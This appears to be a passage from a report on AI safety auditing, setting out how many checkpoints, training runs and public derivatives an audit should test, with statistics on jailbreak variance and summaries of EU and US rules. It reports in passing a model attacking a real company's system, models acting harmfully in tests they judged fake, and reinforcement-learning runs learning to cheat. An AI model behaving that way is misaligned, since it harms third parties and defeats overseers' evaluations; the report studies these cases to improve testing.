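Frequent updates also limit how long a test of one model stays useful. Anthropic's September assessment compared eight production models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was still being tested as an early version in January. Even an exact test of one model is little help in judging what users will have next year unless the results carry over to its successors.

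Developers lose most of their control when they publish a model's weights, and the record of a derivative's ancestry then depends on what its maker chooses to write. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had no model card, the document that normally describes a model's uses and risks. Their family trees include only the relationships that uploaders documented. An auditor of public derivatives is therefore more like a microbiologist with an unlabelled isolate.

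An AI developer with good internal records has an advantage over a hospital laboratory. The developer can choose sibling models that differ in one known respect, while the laboratory has to work with whatever strains its patients bring.

### Chance and choice instead of evolution

Bacterial strains differ because bacteria make copying errors, exchange genes (sometimes through phages) and undergo natural selection. Models differ because of chance events in training and because developers make different choices. Training runs do not pass dangerous skills to one another or undergo natural selection. We therefore have no reason to expect the percentages from *E. coli* or group B *Streptococcus* to apply to models. A model family could vary less than anthrax or more than *E. coli*.

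This objection is right about the numbers. Estimates do not transfer well even from one test of a model to another. On HellaSwag, Madaan and colleagues found a standard deviation between training runs of 0.21 percentage points, or a 95% margin of about 0.4. The margin from the limited number of questions was 0.93, more than twice as large. On the hard tasks in BIG-Bench, chance in training mattered more, with a margin of about 1.7 points compared with 1.07 from the questions. If two ordinary benchmarks differ this much, auditors will have to measure the variation in each hazard separately.

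The sampling arithmetic still applies to AI models. If the draws are random and independent, the chance of missing a trait that 5% of a population carries is the same whether a virus or a rounding error introduced it.

Developers can break that condition when they choose which model to release. When they train several candidates, they usually keep the one that scores best, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they used evaluations to choose Olmo 3's final checkpoints. Three models trained from different seeds with the recipe behind the released *ufakzeka-1* failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on an identity test. If a developer kept the best of three such models on that test, an auditor would find about 3 failures. That count would describe the released model fairly but understate the recipe's average of 10. Choosing on some other score might not reduce failures at all. If models that rarely refuse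 seem more helpful, a developer who picks the most helpful candidate could end up with one of the least safe.

People's choices can also push many models in the same direction, a little like natural selection. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market and developers' habits explain why public fine-tunes tend to change in consistent ways, though their evidence concerns the models' descriptions, not their hazards.

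### The price of another sibling

The comparison is weakest at the fourth step of the argument from genomics, that testing several members is worth the cost. Sequencing costs about $5 per billion letters of DNA, so reading a bacterial genome eight times costs about 20 cents. Madaan and colleagues trained each of their seven-billion-weight models on 256 A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 60 hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the roughly 15,300 processor-hours in one run would cost about $31,000, about 150,000 times as much as sequencing the genome.

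Training also costs far more than routine testing. Madaan and colleagues needed eight processors for three and a half hours to run 13 benchmarks on a model, which would cost $56 at $2 per processor-hour. If testing a sibling has a one in a hundred chance of finding a new hazard, testing one that already exists pays off when finding the hazard would avert more than $5,600 of harm. If the developer has to train the sibling first, the harm averted must exceed about $3.1 million.

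A serious audit costs more than a set of benchmarks, so training a sibling model adds proportionally less to the total. If experts charge $50,000 to examine a model, training a seven-billion-weight sibling adds only about 60% to that cost. For larger models, training is again the main expense. Developing the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 from start to finish took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or up to 1.4 million processor-hours, which comes to about $2.8 million at $2 an hour.

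Small models are much cheaper to repeat. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, gives the cost of two smaller sizes.

| Weights | Source | Processor-hours for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | *LinMix* | 233 |
| 4 billion | *LinMix* | About 1,700 |
| 7 billion | Madaan and colleagues | About 15,300 |
| 32 billion | Ettinger and colleagues | Up to 1.4 million |

The processors and the amounts of training text differ, and only the Olmo figure includes post-training, so the table gives only a rough idea of how processor time grows with model size. Still, *LinMix* trained 30 models with one billion weights in about 7,000 processor-hours, less than half the time used for one seven-billion-weight run. Measuring the variation between runs is practical at that size, but researchers don't know how well the result predicts the variation in large models.

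The argument from genomics is therefore much stronger for siblings that already exist than for those someone would have to train. Developers already make many siblings as they work. Ettinger and colleagues spent only about a day and a half of the 56 days on the two midtraining runs of the larger Olmo 3, including merging and evaluation.

The siblings that are cheapest to train may also be the least informative. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, two models that shared a pretraining run but had different post-training seeds had nearly the same jailbreak profile. Testing both would have revealed little about a model from a new pretraining run, which costs more to train. Cheap siblings are more useful for traits that vary in late training, such as misalignment, which Jose and Stastny found to differ between reinforcement-learning runs.

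### One model in many situations

A strain has the same genes in a hospital as in a river, but a model's behaviour depends on its prompt, its tools and whether it classifies the situation as a test. If one model's behaviour varies more between situations than different versions vary in the same situation, an auditor should spend the budget on testing more situations rather than more versions.

Anthropic researchers replayed key moments from the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's system, and varied the information given to the model. In the unmodified replays, the model kept engaging with the system about 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

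Differences between models were similar in size. In a simulated exercise, Anthropic found that eight Claude models took severely harmful actions in 12% to 82% of runs, depending on the model. Without Claude Mythos 5, the range was 12% to 39%. The two experiments used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the comparison is rough. The eight models were also separate releases, which probably differ more than repeated training runs of one recipe do.

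In every harmful run of the simulated exercise, the model seemed to believe that the situation was in some way fake. It was right, which makes it hard to tell how it would behave in a real situation.

The jailbreak experiment, which did compare repeated runs, also supports the objection. The 150 models' average jailbreak success rates were within about 15 percentage points of one another, while some prompts worked nearly every time and others hardly ever. An auditor who has tried only a few prompts on one model will usually learn more from new prompts than from a second model.

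Biologists face a milder version of this problem, since strains with the same vaccine target exposed very different amounts of it on their surfaces. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, already says that risk assessments should look beyond a model's weights to the software around it and the computing power available when it runs.

But even when behavior varies widely between situations, it can also vary widely between models, and which model behaves more safely can depend on the situation. Anthropic replayed decision points from three of the incidents with several models and recorded how often each one declined to continue. In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 declined every time and Mythos 5 about 23% of the time. In the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time. These replays are weak evidence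 about how either model would behave from the start, because they covered only one step and each model had to continue from actions that were often another model's. Even so, testers who each saw only one of these two incidents would have reached opposite conclusions about which model was safer.

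## Which versions of a model do developers and regulators test now?

Developers mostly test the weights they are about to release. They also test a few close relatives, such as a version without safety training, and sometimes reason from results on an older sister model. The rules in Europe and the United States largely let developers choose which versions to test.

### Final snapshots and helpful-only versions

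A system card is a developer's document describing a new model and reporting its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company saves snapshots throughout training and that the results come from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise.

Fable and Mythos have identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure what the model can do, and Fable to measure the behavior the public will encounter. Comparing the two shows how well the safeguards work, but not how much models with different weights differ.

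The helpful-only version counts as a sibling because it was trained differently. Anthropic used it to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. It scored within the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and may have become too easy to be informative.

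Outside evaluators may receive a version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, a version without that training, or both. They may have little time to test them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess how well it could do AI research. METR ran a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what was already known about earlier models.

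Anthropic replaced both products in November. The replacements again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the new card's opening section and those of earlier cards, so the policy on snapshots has probably not changed.

### One name, several versions

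OpenAI updates its models often, so the same name can refer to different weights at different times. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the results published at a model's launch describe the version tested then, while a new card's results for older models may come from later versions. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol in two cards may therefore come from different versions of the model.

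New releases get new tests. OpenAI published five rounds of results in eleven weeks. It published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on two sister models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, when the company updated both models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Both October documents have sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and alignment. Retesting is sensible because one release's refusals poorly predict the next one's.

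Some of the tests still favour the newest model. In one comparison, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models naturally did worse, as OpenAI acknowledges. A good score on attacks tailored to a predecessor is weak evidence of general resistance, and the same is true of the jailbreaks that Mitra replayed across Gemma generations. OpenAI's second test was fairer to the older models because its attackers could read each answer and change their approach.

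Developers also have to choose which reasoning setting to test. In a document on its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes running all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting used in deployment, because it covers most use. It ran capability assessments at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but neither set of tests measures how reliably the same weights refuse when reasoning at length.

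Some testing now happens before release. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that Astra-based models had to pass before staff could use them widely as coding agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes precautions at each stage from research to public release. Since the autumn, the company has also monitored every reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

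Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", with shorter model cards for individual models. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. He said these versions can behave very differently from the original model. The experiments on fine-tuning support him, although a company may run tests that it doesn't publish. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to protocols for detecting dangerous levels of capability throughout a model's life.

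### The near-final checkpoint of o1

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, its first full reasoning model, is the best-known case of a developer applying test results from one checkpoint to another. OpenAI tested refusals and jailbreaks on the version it released on 5 December. It used a near-final checkpoint for the tests of dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework and for red-teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.

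OpenAI said the two checkpoints shared a base model and differed only by incremental post-training, which had made the model better at following instructions and formats, so it judged that the earlier results still applied. The card did not cover an improved o1 that the company launched on 17 December.

In an April 2025 *Financial Times* article about how little time OpenAI was allowing for safety tests, a former member of the company's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were basically identical to the released models.

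OpenAI's argument is fairly good for capabilities, because light post-training seems to change dangerous knowledge less than it changes refusals. Repeating the refusal tests on the release version was also the right precaution. The argument is harder to defend for red-teaming, which looks for gaps in the safeguards and for harmful tendencies. Late training can change both, as the Olmo 3 and o3 checkpoints showed, and a developer can't assume that an update changed them only slightly because it was meant to improve formatting. The easiest check would have been to repeat a sample of the red-teamers' successful attacks on the final weights.

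### Reasoning from sister models

Companies also use what they know about earlier models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The comparison narrows what Anthropic has to establish, but the company still had to test Opus 5 to know that it had no new concerning properties.

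Tests of related models would have predicted some of the next Opus model's hazards but not others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from its sister model, Mythos 5.1, in tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the company's second threshold. Mythos's results would have been a good guide to these risks. But in tests as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so a forecast from its predecessors would have been too optimistic.

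Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues explicitly from family history, claiming that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. Its other claims concern how those models were trained and the results of their own alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

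That argument depends on an estimate of how much models differ, and a series of releases gives only a rough one. Each release changes the data, size and training methods together. Even if releases were independent draws from a fixed population, which they are not, ten in a row without a particular fault would leave a 95% upper limit of 26% on the share of releases that have it.

### The European code of practice

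The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring tests of several versions. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, and three of its provisions determine which versions get tested.

Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Throughout the model's life, developers must also run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points they define. A trigger might be an amount of time or training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it has. The tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. A developer who follows this measure will test several checkpoints of one run, which should catch a trend such as growing reward-seeking but will not show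 whether another run would have the same trend.

Measure 3.5 requires developers, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the "fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model if one exists. These versions are good choices for finding out what a model could do in the worst case. They are less useful for finding the weakest safeguards, because the version that is easiest to jailbreak may be neither the most capable nor the one from which the developer deliberately removed safeguards.

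Appendix 2.2 sets out when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The status applies to one type of risk at a time. It exempts the developer from providing that access, from publishing a summary, and from the usual requirement for outside evaluation before release. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works.

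The developer must then meet three conditions. First, it must look for ways the new model could cause the harm and foresee none that differ materially from those for the reference model. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

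The benchmark condition treats a lower score as safer, so its drafters evidently had dangerous skills in mind. The condition works fairly well for those skills, because skills vary little between similar models. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, which varied more than skills between the runs that Chang and colleagues compared.

The last condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only *known* differences count. A developer who has not thoroughly tested the new model's refusals may not know of any. The exemption is therefore easier to justify for a risk that depends mainly on capability than for one that the developer controls by training the model to refuse.

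The code also requires developers to update their reports to the EU's AI Office when a model changes materially, for example through further post-training. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

### When a modified model counts as new

Which versions get tested depends largely on what the law means by "a model". The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start a model's lifecycle at its large pretraining run and include everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The legal unit is therefore closer to a strain than to a species or an isolate. All the checkpoints and post-trained versions that a company makes from one pretraining run count as one model, while a second run of the same recipe would produce another.

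Different guidelines apply when somebody else does the fine-tuning. As a rule of thumb, the modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Few fine-tunes come near that. Computing power rises roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Yet as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken its refusals. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to which fine-tunes have become dangerous, though it may be a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork.

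California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report. The law does not cover a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model unless they themselves use as much computing power as a frontier developer.

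New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Illinois will go further in one respect, because its law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could usefully ask how a company decides which versions to test. But an annual audit cannot keep up with changes to the weights if companies continue to publish five rounds of results in eleven weeks.

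### Repeated training runs

None of these rules requires a developer to train a model twice from the same recipe and compare the results. The European code asks for reproducible evaluations, meaning that another team should get consistent results by repeating the test under the same conditions, which it can do with a single set of weights.

The companies' accounts of which versions they test don't mention repeated runs either. Anthropic refers to snapshots, a helpful-only version and different iterations for outside evaluators. OpenAI refers to versions at launch and later versions. All of these are useful for judging a particular release, and several are siblings that the developer has already made. But a company could follow its own policy and every rule described here without learning whether a second run of its training recipe would produce a model harder or easier to misuse.

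## How many models should an audit test, and how should they be chosen?

A developer needs to test only one model to vouch for a single release, but may need to test dozens to show that one training recipe is safer than another. The number depends on the claim and on the sources of error in the safety score. Asking a model more questions and training more models reduce different errors, so neither can replace the other.

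### Four sources of error

Suppose an auditor tests one model and reports that jailbreaks succeed half the time against models trained with the same recipe. That figure could be wrong. The auditor might have got a different result by running the same prompts again or by choosing other prompts. The result might also have differed if the developer had post-trained the same base model with another seed, or pretrained another base model on the same data.

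*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Four models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The temperature sets how randomly the software picks each word. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

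Many of these changes were minor. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of requests with a change fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge's labels were also inconsistent for nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies at the lowest temperature.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label for 92.5% of requests, and the majority of ten answers matched it for 97.8%. One answer per request may be enough to estimate an average over hundreds of requests, because chance refusals and chance compliances largely cancel. It isn't enough to show that a particular request is safe, because an attacker can ask again. Larsen put the median number of tries needed at two, among requests that a model ever complied with.

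The choice of prompts adds error because some prompts are harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If an auditor analyzes two models' scores as if the models had answered different questions, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question lowers that to between 2 and 4 points, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Auditors should therefore give every sibling the same prompts.

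The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues can be used to compare all four errors. The figures below are for a single model's average success rate, in percentage points, based on WildGuard's labels.

| Source of error | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers (20 per prompt) | 0.15 |
| Choice of prompts (3,212 of them) | About 0.6 |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 |

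The figure for prompts is a rough calculation based on how much success rates varied between prompts on one recipe, and it treats the prompts as a random sample. The other three figures are the team's own estimates. In a test this large, nearly all the error comes from testing only one model.

### Why more prompts don't help

Think of a model's result on one prompt as a sum of four parts:

result = recipe's average + model's deviation + prompt's deviation + chance

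Every new prompt brings a new difficulty and a new piece of luck, so these average out over many prompts. The model's deviation is the same each time, so it stays in the average at full size. For N prompts,

error variance = V_model + V_prompt / N

where V_model is the variance between models of the recipe, and V_prompt combines the differences between prompts with the chance in the answers. Increasing N shrinks only V_prompt / N.

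A common shortcut for estimating the noise in an average is to measure the noise on each question and divide by the number of questions. Wang also notes that this works only if the randomness acts separately on each question. The seed that picks the words of an answer meets this condition, but a training seed affects all the answers at once.

If half of all attempts succeed and the auditor takes one answer to each prompt, V_prompt is 0.25. The error from prompts and answers then equals the 3.44-point error from having one model when N is about 210. At that point the total error is about 4.9 points, and with a million prompts it would still be 3.4. An auditor who has already used several hundred prompts to estimate a recipe's average should spend the next dollar on another model. (More prompts remain useful for finding new attacks on the model at hand.)

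An ordinary significance test can also fail to account for the error from training. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a benchmark of factual questions, a test based on the questions found more significant differences than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag it found fewer. A researcher who relied on such a test could mistake a lucky training run for a better recipe.

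### Pretraining runs and post-trainings

An auditor can increase the number of models by pretraining more base models or by post-training the same ones again. If R pretraining runs each receive P post-trainings,

error variance of the recipe's average = V_run / R + V_post / (R × P)

V_run is the variance between pretraining runs, and V_post is the variance between post-trainings of one run. Repeating the post-training reduces only the V_post term. Chang and colleagues used this formula to calculate the typical error for several designs.

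| Pretraining runs | Post-trainings of each | Models tested | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.69 |

Two models from separate pretraining runs give a better estimate than four from one run. Post-training a single run six times would leave an error of about 2.9 points, and further repeats could not reduce it below about 2.7. To get the error down to one point, a developer needs at least eight pretraining runs, however often it post-trains each one.

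These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for one pretraining run with four post-trainings overlaps the interval for two runs with one post-training each. The data also don't establish that the pretraining run contributes more to the average success rate than the post-training seed does, although the pretraining run clearly contributed more on harmless prompts.

The best design also depends on cost. In this experiment, a pretraining run took about 745 processor-hours, and post-training and testing a model took about 32. For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when

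P = √((V_post / V_run) × (c_run / c_post))

where c_run is the cost of one pretraining run and c_post the cost of post-training and testing one model. That comes to 3.7, or about four post-trainings per run. Going from one post-training to four on each of three runs would raise the cost by about 12% and lower the error from 1.99 to 1.69 points. If the pretraining runs already exist, c_run is zero, and each model tested should come from a different run until there are none left.

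Repeating the post-training is much less useful for learning *which* jailbreaks work. When Chang and colleagues used one model to estimate each prompt's success rate across models trained with the same recipe, the pretraining run accounted for 67% of the noise and the post-training seed for only 6%. The rest came from sampling answers. The estimate's reliability rose from 0.76 with one model to 0.90 with one model from each of three pretraining runs. Adding a second post-training of each run raised it only to 0.92.

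### Comparing two recipes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether recipe A is safer than recipe B. If single runs of each recipe have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs has a typical error of s√(2/n). To detect a true difference of d, the developer needs

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² s² / d²

runs of each recipe. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

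| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per recipe to detect 5 points | Runs per recipe to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3.44 points | 8 | 47 |
| 5 points | 16 | 99 |

The developer has to train models with both recipes, so the last row implies 32 runs in total to detect a 5-point difference and 198 to detect a 2-point one. At about $31,000 for each seven-billion-weight run, the totals would be roughly $1 million and $6 million. A 90% chance of detection would take about a third more runs. When n is small, the formula slightly understates the number of runs needed because it treats s as known.

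The hardest number to obtain is often s. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that estimate is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four runs per recipe if the true standard deviation were 2.3, and about 480 if it were 27.7.

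Even so, the three runs were useful. The team had already recorded five conclusions from comparisons of single runs, and the spread between seeds was large enough to invalidate all five. A few repeat runs can show that a comparison is unreliable, even when they are too few to measure the spread precisely.

Adding runs narrows the interval around the estimated standard deviation quickly at first. With three runs, the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With five, the upper limit is just under three times the estimate, and with ten it is less than twice. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CRAX*, where they trained simulated robots under safety limits. The intervals around average scores narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they mostly used ten.

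A developer can also estimate s by combining a few runs from each of many recipes. Two runs of each of ten recipes would estimate s about as well as 11 runs of one recipe, if the runs vary by a similar amount within every recipe. Chang and colleagues did something similar with three runs of each of their 25 recipes.

Some comparisons need far fewer runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial text improves a model with three billion weights. Without the warm-up, the three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across the benchmarks. The warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one of the three pairs would have given nearly the same answer. The Greek scores also measured ordinary skills but varied far more, so a developer needs to measure s for each training method and test.

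### Traits that only some runs develop

Averages suit a hazard that every model has to some degree, such as weak refusals. Other hazards, such as a cheating trick that a model happens to learn during reinforcement learning, may appear in only some runs. For these, an auditor can use the same detection rule as a laboratory looking for a rare strain.

If one run in five develops the trait, three independent runs will all lack it 51% of the time (0.8³). After three clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs with the trait is still 63%, and it takes 14 clean runs to bring that limit below 20%. If one run in five has the trait but the test detects it in only four out of five runs that have it, an auditor who tests three runs will miss it 59% of the time.

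The runs must also be independent at the stage where the trait arises. Repeating reinforcement learning from one starting model is enough for a trick that reinforcement learning discovers by chance, but not for weaknesses that depend on the pretraining run, because every copy will inherit them. An auditor can save a lot of money by working out the stage of training at which a hazard could first arise and repeating only the stages from there on.

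### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

Lu and colleagues branched six models from a late public checkpoint, which took only 3 billion tokens of pretraining in total. Training six models from scratch to the same point would have taken about 297 billion. This design works well for measuring the effect of the last data before post-training. But all the main branches shared one early run, so comparing them could not show whether another run would have responded in the same way. Branching from checkpoints of two or three separate runs would test that with little extra compute if the checkpoints already exist.

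Repeating the post-training also takes little compute, about 30 processor-hours in the jailbreak experiment. It suits testing for hazards that arise late in training but would miss most of the differences in which jailbreaks work on each model.

A developer may be able to use the last checkpoints of a single training run to estimate the variation between runs, without training another model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with one billion weights each, changing the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks with more variable scores between these models also tended to have more variable scores over the last checkpoints of a single run. Across benchmarks, the spread over the last checkpoints explained 82% of the variation in the effect of starting weights and 86% of the variation in the effect of data order.

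This shortcut works for tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, but nobody has shown that it works for hazards. It could easily fail for jailbreaks, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training and may have the same weak spots even if another run would have different ones.

Small models are another substitute. *DataDecide* (2025), which introduced the model collection used in the jailbreak experiment, trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from four million to one billion weights. It tested how often small models rank two recipes in the same order as the largest ones. Heineman and colleagues found that small models predicted this order more reliably on benchmarks where the differences between recipes' scores were large relative to the noise between checkpoints.

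Ordering most pairs of recipes correctly may not be enough to pick a good one. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined the same collection and found that the share of correctly ordered pairs never guaranteed a choice within one percentage point of the best recipe. A few wrong orderings can lead to a poor choice if they involve recipes that perform very differently.

These studies measured skills, and small models seem less useful for predicting jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues compared their models' jailbreak profiles with that of the public one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, which had similar post-training. The correlation was 0.67 for their own one-billion-weight models, 0.44 at 300 million weights and 0.32 at 150 million. By WildGuard's labels, 78% of jailbreak attempts against the smallest models succeeded, compared with 49% at one billion weights. Small runs can help a developer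 plan an experiment by giving a rough value for s, but the attacks that work on them would poorly predict which ones work on a large model.

### The most capable version

For dangerous skills, an auditor can try to build the worst version of a model instead of sampling many versions to find it. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

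The resulting models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, they were perhaps slightly more capable than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. A developer can learn more about what outsiders might make by testing one model that has been trained well to be as dangerous as possible than by testing dozens of harmless fine-tunes.

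The result is only an estimate of the upper limit, because someone with better data or a newer method could later train a more capable version. An ordinary helpful-only version gives a weaker bound, since removing refusals doesn't teach a model new skills. Neither version can show how often the released model will misbehave without being asked, or which jailbreaks will get past its safeguards.

### Sampling public derivatives

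Auditors can't build a worst case for every tendency that fine-tuning might produce, so they also need to test some published derivatives. There may be thousands, and many will be near-copies. An auditor should group them by parent and by how their makers changed them, then sample from each group. Otherwise, compressed copies could fill most of the sample.

Within each group, the auditor can give every model the same chance of selection or favour popular ones. An equal-chance sample estimates the share of derivatives that carry a hazard, while a sample weighted by downloads estimates the share of downloads that carry it, which is usually a better guide to how many people are affected. In 59 download-weighted draws, a derivative with 1% of all downloads has a 45% chance of appearing at least once. If it is instead one of 10,000 derivatives with equal chances, its chance of appearing is about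 0.6%. An auditor who draws the same model several times needs to test it only once, but should count the result once for each draw.

Samples weighted by downloads will usually miss obscure models, including any that a few people use for crime. They also miss private fine-tunes. An auditor can reserve part of the budget for derivatives that look risky, such as models whose makers advertise that they removed refusals. The auditor should report those results separately because these models don't represent the rest.

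Grouping by parent is harder when a model has no documentation. A jailbreak profile can help, but less than the best results suggest. With 50 prompts, Chang and colleagues identified the right pretraining run 98% of the time when the post-training differed only in its seed. When the safety data also differed, accuracy was only 14% with 50 prompts and 87% with 1,000. With all 3,211 prompts, they identified all 12 models correctly, though sometimes by a tiny margin. They have not tested the method on models that other people have fine-tuned for other purposes.

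### Which models each claim requires

The counts below that depend on sampling use 95% confidence. The comparison of recipes assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Claim | Models to test | How many |
|---|---|---|
| "This release refuses most of these requests." | The exact weights that users will get | One, with several answers per prompt if individual prompts matter |
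| "The update did not weaken refusals." | The weights before and after the update, on the same prompts | Two |
| "Nobody could easily turn this open model into a serious cyberweapon." | Versions trained to be as capable as possible at hacking | Enough attempts that further training stops raising the score |
| "Safety text at the end of pretraining protects refusals." | Branches with and without the text | A pair from each of several pretraining runs |
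| "Fewer than one in five reinforcement-learning runs will learn to cheat." | The final checkpoints of separate runs from the same starting model | 14, all clean |
| "Recipe A is 5 points harder to jailbreak than recipe B." | Separate pretraining runs of both recipes, each with its own post-training | 16 of each |
| "Fewer than 5% of downloaded derivatives have this hazard." | Public derivatives, drawn in proportion to downloads | 59 draws, all clean |
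| "Our next pretraining run will resist the same jailbreaks." | The new model, once it exists | One |
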